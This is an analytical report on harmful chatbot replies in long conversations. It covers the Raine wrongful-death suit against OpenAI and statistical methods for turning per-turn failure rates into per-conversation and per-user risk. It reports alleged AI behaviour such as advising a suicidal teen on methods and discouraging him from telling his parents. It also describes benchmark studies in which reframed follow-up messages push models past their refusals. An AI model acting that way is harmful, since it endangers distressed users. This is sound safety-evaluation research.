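# Harmful replies in long AI conversations: failure rates, memory and reliability targets

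## When one harmful reply can outweigh many good ones

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which build a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from likely continuations. So the same message can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it, and a *conversation* is a series of turns in a single chat. *Assistants*, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose chatbots that people use mainly for questions and tasks. *Companions* are products built for an ongoing personal relationship with a simulated character. The two categories overlap, since many people confide in an assistant as they would in a friend. In both, the model plays a *persona*, a character that comes from the model's training, the operator's instructions and the stored history. Many products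 also have *memory*, which means the software saves information from earlier conversations and gives it to the model in later ones.

A *harmful turn* is a turn whose reply breaks a stated safety standard. The *judge* who decides this may be a person or another language model. An *at-risk turn* is one in which the user's situation makes a bad reply dangerous, for instance because the message contains a sign of suicidal intent. If a model answers ten thousand questions about recipes and spreadsheets without fault, we still learn very little about how it will answer someone in crisis.

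### The Raine lawsuit

The best-known dispute over such replies concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Raine began telling ChatGPT about his mental health in November 2024 and about suicide in January, according to the complaint as outlined in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025). The parents allege that the chatbot then discouraged him from telling them, advised him on methods and helped him with a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how severe the conversations were but did not end them, Fortune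 (2025) reported.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, report more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. That is about 1,500 turns if the figure includes the chatbot's messages, or about 3,000 if it doesn't.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing of 25 November 2025, described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Raine reported having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint had used "selective portions of his chats" that needed more context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the court filing "disturbing".

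Part of this disagreement is about counting. OpenAI's figure describes good turns, the complaint describes the worst ones, and both descriptions could be accurate at once. (Neither settles causation, which is a separate question and the harder one.)

No trial has tested the allegations yet. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined Raine with eleven other suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. Allan Brooks, whose chat transcripts safety researchers have since studied, filed one of the eleven. By July there were about two dozen suits, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last years. The judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August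 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In mid-October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits that it expects to join the proceeding.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, the chatbot refers a user to a hotline at the first mention of suicidal intent, yet much later in the same long exchange it writes something its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said it was researching ways to maintain safe behaviour across conversations, so that a user who expresses suicidal intent in one chat still gets an appropriate response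 in the next. The post gives no failure rates and is not an admission about Raine's chats. But OpenAI holds the logs, and an average would be misleading for the pattern it describes, in which a dangerous reply comes near the end of a long run of correct ones.

### Scoring a conversation by its weakest turn

Suppose a judge gives every reply a safety score between 0 and 1, with 1 for a fully safe reply. The *weakest-turn view* is that a conversation is as safe as its least safe reply. If the turns score s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the conversation scores

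Wₙ = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

The obvious alternative is to take the mean of the same numbers. Researchers used both methods before companion products became a safety topic. *Soda-Eval* (2024), a study of automatic scoring for everyday dialogue, presents whole-dialogue scores computed both ways.

The two can rank products in opposite orders. Take one ten-turn conversation with each of two chatbots:

| Product | Turn scores | Mean | Minimum |
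|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine replies at 1.0, one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| B | ten replies at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

Product A gives excellent replies except for one, which tells a distressed user something dangerous. Product B is a little clumsy throughout, too vague or too agreeable, but never dangerous. A has the higher mean score, but B has the higher minimum. If the conversation with A continues for another 90 perfect turns, its mean rises to 0.991 while its minimum stays at 0.1, which seems right if the user acted on the dangerous reply.

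Adding a turn changes the weakest-turn score from Wₙ to Wₙ₊₁ = min(Wₙ, sₙ₊₁), where sₙ₊₁ is the new turn's score. The weakest-turn score can therefore stay level or fall as a conversation grows, but later replies can't raise it.

The share of conversations with a harmful reply isn't comparable between long and short conversations unless the number of turns is taken into account. If two products use the same model, with the same chance of a harmful reply at every turn, but users of the first stop after five turns and users of the second continue for two hundred, far more of the second product's conversations will contain a harmful reply. A comparison has to hold *exposure* fixed, meaning the number of turns, or preferably at-risk turns, that a user has over a stated period. Ignoring exposure distorts the results most for companion products, which are designed for long conversations.

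The share of conversations that contain an unsafe reply can be much larger than the share of replies that are unsafe. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models on users who say they intend to treat themselves medically, in 4,000 conversations of three turns each. It classed 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies as unsafe. About 47% of all replies were unsafe, but 71.6% of conversations contained at least one. The follow-up messages were written to press the model, so the figures describe behaviour under pressure, not everyday use. *CompanionSafe* (2026) also found more unsafe behaviour in longer dialogues. The unsafe rate of the ten character-playing models it tested rose from 9.80% in one-turn dialogues to 28.14% in seven-turn ones.

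The minimum also hides how many replies were harmful. A conversation with one reply at 0.1 gets the same score as a conversation with twenty such replies. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow long dialogues, faces the same trade-off with checklist items instead of turns. Its main measure of usability is a strict score that a response earns only by meeting every item on its checklist, because one wrong amount or one dropped safety constraint can require a person to correct the response. For half of its task types, however, the benchmark leaves out an additional pass-or-fail gate because it "would equate one miss with twenty". A safety report that gives the minimum should also give the number of harmful turns.

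### Three kinds of harm

Whether the minimum is the right summary depends on how the harm comes about.

A model that encourages a suicidal user, or that misses a plain statement of intent and carries on chatting, may do all its damage in that one reply. Scoring a conversation by its worst reply suits these cases, because later good replies don't undo the harm. *TAF-MED* treats medical guidance this way. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn, 495 returned to a safe reply at the third, but *TAF-MED* still counts them as failures because the user already had guidance to act on. Morrin and colleagues criticize turn-by-turn grading and want evaluators to look at the whole course of a dialogue, but they still write that end-point checks "will clearly remain essential for acute hazards".

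Other harm builds up over many mild replies. Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatric researchers, describe users who drift over days or weeks toward delusions or a suicidal crisis. They also describe subtler harms, such as compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can occur even when the chatbot has written nothing overtly unsafe. In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, the plaintiffs' petition to the San Francisco Superior Court similarly alleges that persistent memory, flattery and displays of empathy fostered psychological dependency. Because the alleged harm is cumulative, no single reply would prove or refute the claim.

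The minimum score barely reflects harm that builds up over many replies. If every reply scores 0.9, the minimum is 0.9 after ten turns and still 0.9 after a thousand, while the sum of the shortfalls from 1 grows from 1 to 100. The sum therefore better describes the load on the user, and a threshold on the sum better describes when that load causes injury. A transcript alone won't show where the threshold lies because, as Morrin and colleagues point out, two users can write much the same words in very different states of mind. They would also measure how certain the user feels after a session, how strong the urge to continue is, and how the user sleeps that night.

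The minimum can still partly work here if the judge scores each reply with the full history in view. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for scoring dialogue turn by turn, requires an evaluator to catch cases in which a reply looks acceptable in isolation but the sequence up to that point does not. A judge who sees the whole history could give a very low score to the hundredth agreeable reply to a delusional user, even though the same words would have passed at turn one. The minimum over these scores would then reflect the harm.

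Scoring each reply in the context of the earlier conversation takes more work, and evaluators often skip it. SIM-VAIL audits chatbots using simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities, and its turn-level judge sees only each reply and the user message just before it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which sets out the method, leaves scoring in context to future work because it requires extra judging.

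The same audit provides the best evidence for plain averaging. It scored each conversation both turn by turn and as a whole, and the average turn score closely tracked the whole-conversation score. That result may not hold for longer use, because SIM-VAIL conversations have at most ten turns, too few to show drift over weeks. The whole-conversation score was also a rating of the transcript, not a measure of what happened to a person. Even with a close match across many conversations, the average could be far off for the few that contain a single disastrous reply.

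A later turn can repair some errors. A chatbot gets a date wrong, contradicts itself or misreads a question, the user objects, and the next reply corrects it. Scoring the conversation by its minimum is too harsh for these errors, because even a corrected one lowers the score permanently. A running sum in which a correction cancels the error describes them better, and the relevant total is the one at the moment the user acts. The wording of a reply does not determine whether its error is repairable. A wrong dose is repairable only if the correction arrives before the user takes the medicine; after that, it belongs with the irreversible harms.

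### The case for expected value

The main objection to the weakest-turn view is that it ignores benefits and probabilities. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the company lists learning new skills and navigating health care systems among the uses. Morrin and colleagues, who do not promote the technology, agree that many of the benefits are real. A rule that looks only at the worst reply gives these benefits no weight and, taken to its extreme, would favour a chatbot that responds to every hard message with a refusal.

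The objection is also that expected value already accounts for rare disasters. An evaluator can assign each kind of reply a loss proportional to its severity, multiply that loss by the reply's probability, subtract the total from the product's benefits and compare products on the result. On this view, catastrophic replies need no special rule because their assigned losses are already very large.

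This principle for choosing between products is hard to fault, but it gives a definite answer only once someone has estimated how bad the dangerous reply is. Suppose that, of the two chatbots in the table, A gives its dangerous reply in only one ten-turn conversation in 10,000 and is otherwise perfect, while B is always slightly clumsy, at a loss of 0.2 per reply or 2 per conversation. If other benefits are equal and the dangerous reply causes a loss of L, A's expected loss per conversation is L/10,000, so A is the better product as long as L is below 20,000, which is 100,000 times the loss from a clumsy reply. If the dangerous reply sometimes contributes to a death, reasonable people will disagree about whether L is above or below that threshold, and nobody has measured it.

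An ordinary mean of safety scores implicitly sets how much worse one reply is than another. If the dangerous reply has a shortfall of 0.9 and a clumsy reply has one of 0.2, the mean treats the dangerous reply as four and a half times as bad. Anyone who defends averages by appealing to expected value must justify these severity weights, and the plain mean provides no justification. The weakest-turn approach needs only a standard, a judge and a count of the conversations that contain a breach.

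Because of this objection, the minimum has to be taken over a bounded stretch of use, such as a conversation or a user's month, rather than a whole product. With hundreds of millions of users, a product will almost certainly give some terrible reply, so every large product would score near zero and the measure couldn't rank them. The figure to publish is the share of stretches whose minimum falls below the standard. For conversations, this is the *per-conversation failure rate*. It is itself an expected value, which assigns a loss of 1 to any conversation with at least one harmful turn and 0 to the rest. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether to take expectations than about whether good turns can offset bad ones in the same conversation. They shouldn't offset a harmful reply that a user in crisis may act on within the hour.

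A simpler answer to the worry about refusals is to write a standard that counts abandoning a distressed user as a breach. A chatbot that refuses everything would then fail the standard at the at-risk turns. Morrin and colleagues note that imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes, and that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt the calming effect of a crisis line. They add that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

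## From failures per turn to failures per conversation and per user

The *per-turn failure rate*, written p, is the share of replies that break the safety standard. Getting from there to a rate per conversation takes one line of algebra, provided that every turn carries the same risk and that the outcome of one turn has no bearing on the next. Each turn then goes well with probability 1 − p, all n turns go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one harmful turn is

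F(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Per-turn failure rate | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns | A year at 10 turns a day | A year at 100 turns a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 97.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 30.6% | 97.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.010% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 30.6% |
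| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0010% | 0.010% | 0.10% | 0.36% | 3.6% |

The formula gives the same result however the replies are divided into chats, so the last two columns show rates per user per year. One failure in a million replies is nearly safe for someone who sends ten messages a day, who has a 0.36% chance of at least one failure in a year. For a companion user who sends 100 messages a day, the chance is 3.6%.

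While n × p is far below 1, F(n) is almost exactly n × p, so ten times the use means ten times the risk. Beyond that range, F(n) grows more slowly than n × p. F(n) passes one half at about 0.69/p turns, which is 69 turns for a model that fails once in 100 replies and 693 for one that fails once in 1,000.

Solving for p gives the per-turn rate that a product needs in order to stay within a chosen F:

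p = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n).

To hold the yearly figure to 1%, a model can fail about once in 363,000 replies if its users take ten turns a day, and about once in 3.6 million if they take 100. (The 1% is only a round number for the arithmetic; choosing a target is a separate question.)

### When the risk changes from turn to turn

Real conversations are less uniform than this. A model may handle an opening message well and the fifth follow-up badly, and the user's messages change too. The *hazard* at turn t, written hₜ, is the chance that turn t is the first harmful one, given that none came before it. The chance of getting through n turns without harm is the product of the chances of getting through each:

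S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ), and F(n) = 1 − S(n).

This version does not require turns to be independent, because each hazard is the probability of a failure given that no earlier turn has failed. If every hazard equals p, it reduces to the simple formula.

A small absolute increase in the hazard late in a conversation can account for most of the total failure rate. If a model's hazard is 1 in 10,000 per turn for the first 50 turns and 1 in 1,000 for the next 50, its failure rate over 100 turns is 5.4%. An evaluator who tested only the first 50 turns and extrapolated would expect 1.0%.

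To estimate the hazard at each turn from transcripts, an evaluator divides the number of first failures at that turn by the number of conversations that reached it without a failure. Subtracting each hazard from 1 and multiplying the results gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard measure in medical statistics, of the probability that a conversation has had no failure so far. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a paper on training models that handle both images and text, uses this estimate for dialogues of up to ten turns. In that paper, a dialogue fails at the first turn whose safety score drops below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3.

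The method accounts for conversations that end early. Suppose that of 1,000 chats, ten fail at turn 1 and another 490 end there without failing. Of the 500 that continue, ten fail at turn 2. The hazards are 1% and 2%, so the failure rate over two turns is 3.0%. Dividing the 20 failures by 1,000 chats gives only 2%, because half the chats never had a second turn. The method works only if the people who leave face the same risk as those who stay. That is doubtful in companion products, where lonely or distressed users may well be more likely to keep typing.

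The hazard at a given turn can differ greatly from the per-turn failure rate. *TAF-MED*, the study of users who intend to treat themselves, publishes counts for every possible sequence of labels, which is enough to calculate both. At turn 1, 1,054 of 4,000 conversations fail, a hazard of 26.4%. Of the 2,946 that remain, 1,585 first fail at turn 2, a hazard of 53.8%. That leaves 1,361, of which 225 first fail at turn 3, a hazard of 16.5%. The per-turn failure rate at turn 3 is much higher, at 53.1% (2,122 of 4,000 replies), because 1,897 of the unsafe replies come in conversations that had already failed.

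Combining the hazards necessarily gives the observed total of 71.6%. Treating the three per-turn rates as independent would give 87%, which is too high because failures cluster in the same conversations. After an unsafe first reply, 88.8% of second replies were unsafe, compared with 53.7% after a safe one.

That clumping may occur because some scenarios and models are weak from the start and fail repeatedly, or because an unsafe reply stays in the chat history that the model reads and makes the next reply more likely to be unsafe. *TAF-MED* can't distinguish between these explanations, because each model continued from its own first reply. The study also ran models at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it, which largely removes the random choice between continuations. Most of the variation must therefore lie between scenarios and models rather than between repeated samples.

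### CompanionEval and the failure of the simple formula

CompanionEval, the benchmark in *CompanionSafe*, allows a direct test of the compounding formula on companion-style dialogue. It has 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. Each setting combines a user with a particular background, a matching companion character, and a scenario aimed at one specific bad behaviour. A language model plays the user and talks to the model under test, which plays the companion. The simulated user is told to stay in character and keep up the pressure when the companion deflects or reassures. The companion model is given only its character description and the dialogue, not the behaviour being tested.

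The researchers tested ten models at four lengths, generating a fresh set of dialogues for each length. They made 52,000 attempts, of which 819 ended early because the simulated user's safety filter stopped them. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave one verdict per dialogue. On a sample of 390 dialogues, agreement between its verdicts and human labels had a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

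Failures here range from giving suicide instructions to professing love for someone other than the user, so the totals don't measure how often models give dangerous replies in a crisis. The totals also depend on which model plays the user. In a smaller trial with three of the models, the overall failure rate ranged from 5.13% to 18.65% across simulated users, and the researchers chose the most effective one for the main test.

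The second column of the table below gives the average failure rates that *CompanionSafe* reports. The other columns are illustrative calculations from its published figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Turns | Observed | Independence, one rate for all | Independence, one rate per model | Fixed but uneven rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% | 19.4% |
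| 5 | 25.1% | 40.3% | 35.7% | 24.7% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 51.4% | 43.7% | 28.3% |

Compounding the one-turn rate predicts that about 51% of seven-turn dialogues will fail. The observed figure is little more than half of that.

Differences between models explain part of the gap. One-turn failure rates run from 1.24% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 23.18% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, and a model with a high rate has less room to get worse. Compounding each model's rate separately and then averaging lowers the prediction to 43.7%, which is still far too high. If the one-turn rates are accurate, most of the variation must be between settings within each model. The results by category support this. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 3.80% of all dialogues, averaged over the four lengths, but in 27.00% of those that tested for infidelity.

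### What uneven risk does to the total

The last column of the table comes from a *beta-binomial* model. Each combination of a setting and a tested model gets its own per-turn rate, which stays fixed throughout the dialogue. The rates vary from one combination to the next according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The chance of no failure in n turns is then the product

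S(n) = [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)].

With a = 0.175 and b = 1.61, the model comes within half a percentage point of all four observed totals. The close fit is only limited evidence for the model, because two adjustable parameters are being fitted to four points on a smooth curve. If the model is right, the risk is very uneven. The mean per-turn rate is 9.8%, but half of the combinations have a rate below about 1% and roughly one in eight has a rate above 30%.

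In this model, the hazard across all dialogues at turn t is a/(a + b + t − 1). It falls from 9.8% at turn 1 to 6.3% at turn 2 and 2.2% at turn 7, even though no single combination gets safer. The combinations most likely to fail tend to do so early and leave the count, which lowers the average hazard among those that remain.

Medical statisticians call the hidden differences between individuals *frailty*. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, give an example from an imaginary clinical trial. Half of the untreated patients have a constant death rate of 0.5 per unit of time, and the other half 0.1. The group's death rate starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 because the high-risk patients tend to die sooner. By time 5, they make up only 21 of the 173 survivors.

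The same selection complicates a well-known result about chatbots under pressure. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) followed nine models that had answered a factual question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?". An abrupt change between one message and the next sharply raised the hazard of a wrong answer. A larger total change so far went with a lower hazard, which they interpret as the model adapting. They found this association with two kinds of statistical model. However, a conversation must continue for a while without a wrong answer to accumulate much change, so conversations that were less prone to failure from the start would show the same association even if no model adapted.

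Uneven risk matters more as exposure grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts to make models answer 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as (1 − p)ⁿ predicts. Averaged over all requests, that chance usually shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a minority of requests almost never succeed. Llama 3 8B was the exception. It answered every request within the allowed attempts, and its average chance of every attempt failing fell much faster.

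If per-turn failure rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution across dialogues, the share of dialogues still unharmed after n turns falls roughly as n^(−a) for large n. Extending the CompanionEval illustration to 100 turns on this basis gives a failure rate of about 54%. Assuming instead that every turn has an independent 9.8% chance of failure gives more than 99.99%. Both figures start from the same one-turn result, but neither is a forecast, since nobody ran CompanionEval beyond seven turns.

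### Where the failures start

*CompanionSafe* also reports that, of the seven-turn dialogues that failed, 16.42% first failed at turn 1, 43.56% after turn 3, and 15.92% at turn 6 or 7. These shares and the overall failure rate of 28.14% give the hazard at each turn. The hazard at turn 1 is 16.42% of 28.14%, or 4.6%. The hazard at turn 2 is the failure rate among the remaining 95.4% of dialogues, and so on. Where the paper gives one share for two turns, the table shows the average hazard per turn.

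| Turn | Share of failures, reported | Share of failures, uneven-rates model | Hazard per turn, from reported shares | Hazard per turn, uneven-rates model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 34.7% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| 2–3 | 40.0% | 33.9% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| 4–5 | 27.6% | 18.7% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| 6–7 | 15.9% | 12.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Taken at face value, the reported shares rule out the uneven-rates model. If every combination had a fixed failure rate, the overall hazard could only fall, because the conversations that had not yet failed would increasingly come from the safer combinations. Instead, it rises from 4.6% to 6.1% before declining. This could happen if the simulated user is meant to press harder each time the companion deflects, or if the model's behaviour shifts as the dialogue goes on.

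However, 9.8% of first replies fail in one-turn dialogues, compared with apparently only 4.6% in seven-turn dialogues. The first turn should be the same in both, because the published prompts tell neither the simulated user nor the companion how long the dialogue will be. Drift can't explain the difference, because nothing has had time to drift by the first turn, and chance can't explain it with more than 12,000 dialogues at each length.

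Labelling is the more likely cause. The judge gives a verdict on the whole dialogue and then quotes evidence, and the researchers take the earliest quoted reply as the start of the failure. If the judge quotes the most flagrant reply and skips a milder one before it, the recorded start will be too late. The judge's input also shows how many turns the dialogue has, and the judge may be stricter about a lone reply than about the opening of a longer exchange. Human reviewers checked the verdicts on whole dialogues but not the turn at which each dialogue went wrong.

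So the mismatch between 35% and 16.4% is weaker evidence than it seems. The 35% is 9.80 divided by 28.14, so it does not depend on the Beta distribution. Any account in which first turns are alike at both lengths will predict it, with or without drift. Labeling every reply separately, as *TAF-MED* does, would settle the question.

Results for one model, MiniMax-M3, hint at rising risk without relying on those labels. If failure rates differ between dialogues but stay fixed from turn to turn, the total always falls below the independence figure. MiniMax-M3 failed in 2.63% of one-turn dialogues, which compounds to 17.0% at seven turns, but it failed in 18.45% of seven-turn dialogues. It also exceeded the independence figure at three and five turns. However, the one-turn rate is based on only about 34 failures, so sampling error could explain the excess, and the other nine models all stayed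 below the independence figure.

### One curve, several explanations

Even with perfect labels, a curve of total failures against length cannot separate uneven risk from drift. At least three different worlds would produce the totals in the last column of the CompanionEval table:

- Every setting is equally risky, and the hazard falls from 9.8% at turn 1 to 2.2% at turn 7.
- Settings differ in risk, and the risk in each stays constant from turn to turn.
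- Every setting that fails has a fixed breaking point. In 9.8% of cases it comes at turn 1, in 5.7% at turn 2, in 3.9% at turn 3, and so on. Within each such case the hazard is zero until the breaking point and then jumps to one.

A safety team would respond quite differently to these scenarios, because in the last one the harmful replies all come in long conversations, while in the first a user's risk keeps falling after the opening turns.

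Researchers who study AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, have already run into this difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard as a baseline for how success declines with task length. In 2026, Ord used further data to revise this to a hazard that declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length can't support this revision. A standard form of the curve that seems to show a falling hazard can always come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, and it can also come from tasks whose hazards rise.

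Running the same setting more than once can break the tie. Zhao shows that, under stated assumptions, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed contains the information that a single-run curve lacks. The idea carries over to conversations. Suppose an evaluator runs each CompanionEval setting twice with the same model, for seven turns each time. The three worlds then make different predictions, again as an illustration:

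| Explanation | One run fails | Both runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal settings, falling hazard | 28.3% | 8.0% |
| Uneven settings, constant hazards | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| Fixed breaking points | 28.3% | 28.3% |

If runs fail independently, a failure is bad luck and a second run is no more likely to fail than any other, but a failure caused by the setting recurs every time. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, treat a gap between repeated-run results and the independence prediction as a sign of hidden variation in failure rates. This gap is large for agents. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, while independence predicted about 60%.

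Repeated runs must also be independent once the setting is fixed. If a shared fault affects both runs, the results will be biased towards a rising hazard. Zhao applied the method to public data on software and research tasks from the evaluation group METR and found no model with clear evidence of a declining hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the evidence favoured a rising hazard, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. One assumption is that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, and no task in the data appears at more than one length.

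People who evaluate chatbots have an advantage because they can label each reply in a seven-turn dialogue and so observe the same setting at every length from one to seven turns. If the overall hazard then rises at some point, unevenness alone can't explain it. In *TAF-MED*, the hazard rose from 26.4% to 53.8% between the first and second turns, but the users' messages also changed. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the share of unsafe second replies ranged from 21.5% after questions about pharmacies to 79.9% after "social-comparison" questions. A rising hazard may therefore reflect what the user asks and not how long the chat has run.

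### From conversations to users

The same reasoning applies when moving from failures per conversation to failures per user. One person's conversations involve the same troubles, habits and chosen AI companion, and sometimes a stored memory, so, like the turns of a single conversation, they are not independent.

However the failures clump, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is never more than the sum of the chances at each turn. *TRACE* (2026), which deals with safety over many turns, uses this limit, called the *union bound*. For seven turns at 9.8% the bound is 68.6%, which is not much help, but it is very useful when failures are rare. At one failure per million replies and 3,650 turns a year, the sum is 0.365%, against 0.364% from the compounding formula. Clumping can make the true figure much lower than this, but no higher than 0.365%.

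The ceiling depends on p being the average failure rate over the turns the user actually takes, with the histories that build up in real use. If an evaluator measures p in short chats with calm users and applies it to long chats with distressed ones, the sum may be far too low. Compounding a short-chat rate gives too high a result when risk is uneven, and too low a result when the rate climbs with length or distress. Even if these two errors roughly cancel, the evaluator still doesn't know how large either one is.

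Averages per user can also hide risk that is concentrated in a small group. If a million people each have ten turns a day for a year, and one reply in a million is harmful, the expected number of harmful replies is 3,650. If the risk is spread evenly, about 3,640 people, or 0.36% of users, receive at least one. If all the risk instead falls on 10,000 people in crisis, for whom one reply in 10,000 is harmful, the expected number of harmful replies is the same, but only about 3,060 people receive one. The average per user therefore improves to 0.31%, even though each of those 10,000 people has a 31% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply during the year.

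## How long conversations and lasting personas change a model's behaviour

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, are set in training and don't change during a chat, so the model doesn't learn or tire. Only the input changes. Before each reply, the software gives the model the operator's instructions and the conversation so far, which grows with every turn. If the hazard rises, the cause must be in that text, whether in the model's earlier replies, the user's messages, or the character that the exchange as a whole suggests.

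### The model's own earlier replies

Suppose a user with a spreading infection asks which antibiotic to buy, and the model declines. The user then asks what doctors usually prescribe, and the model names a class of drugs while urging a visit to a clinic. The conversation now contains part of an answer from the model. When the user asks about the dose, the model is likely to give a little more of the answer, because language models basically work by continuing a text in keeping with what is already there.

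*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies this pull on a small scale. The experimenters put "Yes" or "No" in the model's own previous turn and measured how much that shifted the odds of its answer to a different question. They also moved the model's internal state by a fixed amount along one direction. The second answer moved the opposite way for at most 21% of questions in three base models, which have no training as assistants, compared with 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A correction that works for one model may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

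A model's earlier mistakes can also make its later replies worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers planted errors in a model's history and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of errors rose, beyond the loss from length alone. Using larger models reduced the loss from length but not the loss from the model's own mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failed attempts in the context cut the performance of 11 models by 10–20% on reasoning tasks, even when the models had correctly checked the earlier work. Both studies measured wrong answers to problems, so they support the idea that mistakes carry over but don't show how large the effect would be in a conversation with someone in distress.

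A model's tendency to repeat its earlier behaviour can also protect users. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a series of requests from two collections used to test refusals. The models refused about 90% of the time after refusing the previous request, and answered about 70% of the time after answering the previous one. Part of this persistence may come from the requests themselves. The researchers placed similar ones next to each other, and a model that refuses one request about forgery will probably refuse another whatever the history. Shuffling the topics weakened the effect, but this could happen whether the persistence came from the history or from the similarity of the requests.

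Persistence of this kind can make the per-turn failure rate rise while the hazard stays flat. Take a model that gives a harmful reply with probability 0.10 after a safe reply and 0.67 after a harmful one, roughly the rates at which those models answered. If uₜ is the share of harmful replies at turn t, then

uₜ₊₁ = 0.67uₜ + 0.10(1 − uₜ).

The share of harmful replies rises from 10% at turn 1 to 15.7% at turn 2 and 18.9% at turn 3, then levels off at 23.3%. The hazard, which counts only first failures, stays at 10% at every turn, so the rise comes from repeat failures.

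A model's own replies can raise the hazard only if something short of a breach builds up, like the half-answer about antibiotics. *TAF-MED*, the study of users who intend to treat themselves, calls a reply "leaky" if it discloses relevant drug information without recommending a treatment or giving a dose. Among conversations that opened with a safe reply, 224 first became unsafe at turn 3, and 93 of those had a leaky second reply. The published totals only allow bounds on the two failure rates: at least 25% of conversations failed at turn 3 after a leaky second reply, and at most 13% after a safe one. Weaker models may both leak more and fail more, which could explain the difference, and the automatic judge was much less reliable on leaky replies than on the other two labels. Still, the difference is in the direction expected if leaky replies raise the hazard.

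### What the user adds

Users can get a model to abandon a refusal by reframing the request, without arguing. *TAF-MED* used the same prewritten follow-up messages for all eight models, so the messages couldn't adapt to a refusal. They only reframed the original request, by asking what clinicians normally use, what another patient would get or what to request at a pharmacy. This raised the unsafe rate from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, and the rate rose for every model. Among conversations that opened with a safe reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro later turned unsafe in 96.2%, the highest share of any model, and Grok 4.3 in 24.4%, the lowest.

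Grok 4.3's results also show why the fall to 53.1% at the third turn is not very reassuring. Unsafe guidance appeared in 35.6% of its conversations, but an evaluator who compared only the first and last replies would conclude that it became safer, because its unsafe rate went from 14.8% to 25.8% and then to 12.0%. A later refusal doesn't undo a dose the model has already given, and the study counted unsafe guidance even when the same reply included a warning. Two physicians independently labelled 400 of the study's conversations and then settled their differences. The automatic judge agreed with them on 94.3% of replies but was slightly lenient, finding unsafe guidance in 66.0% of those conversations compared with the physicians' 70.5%.

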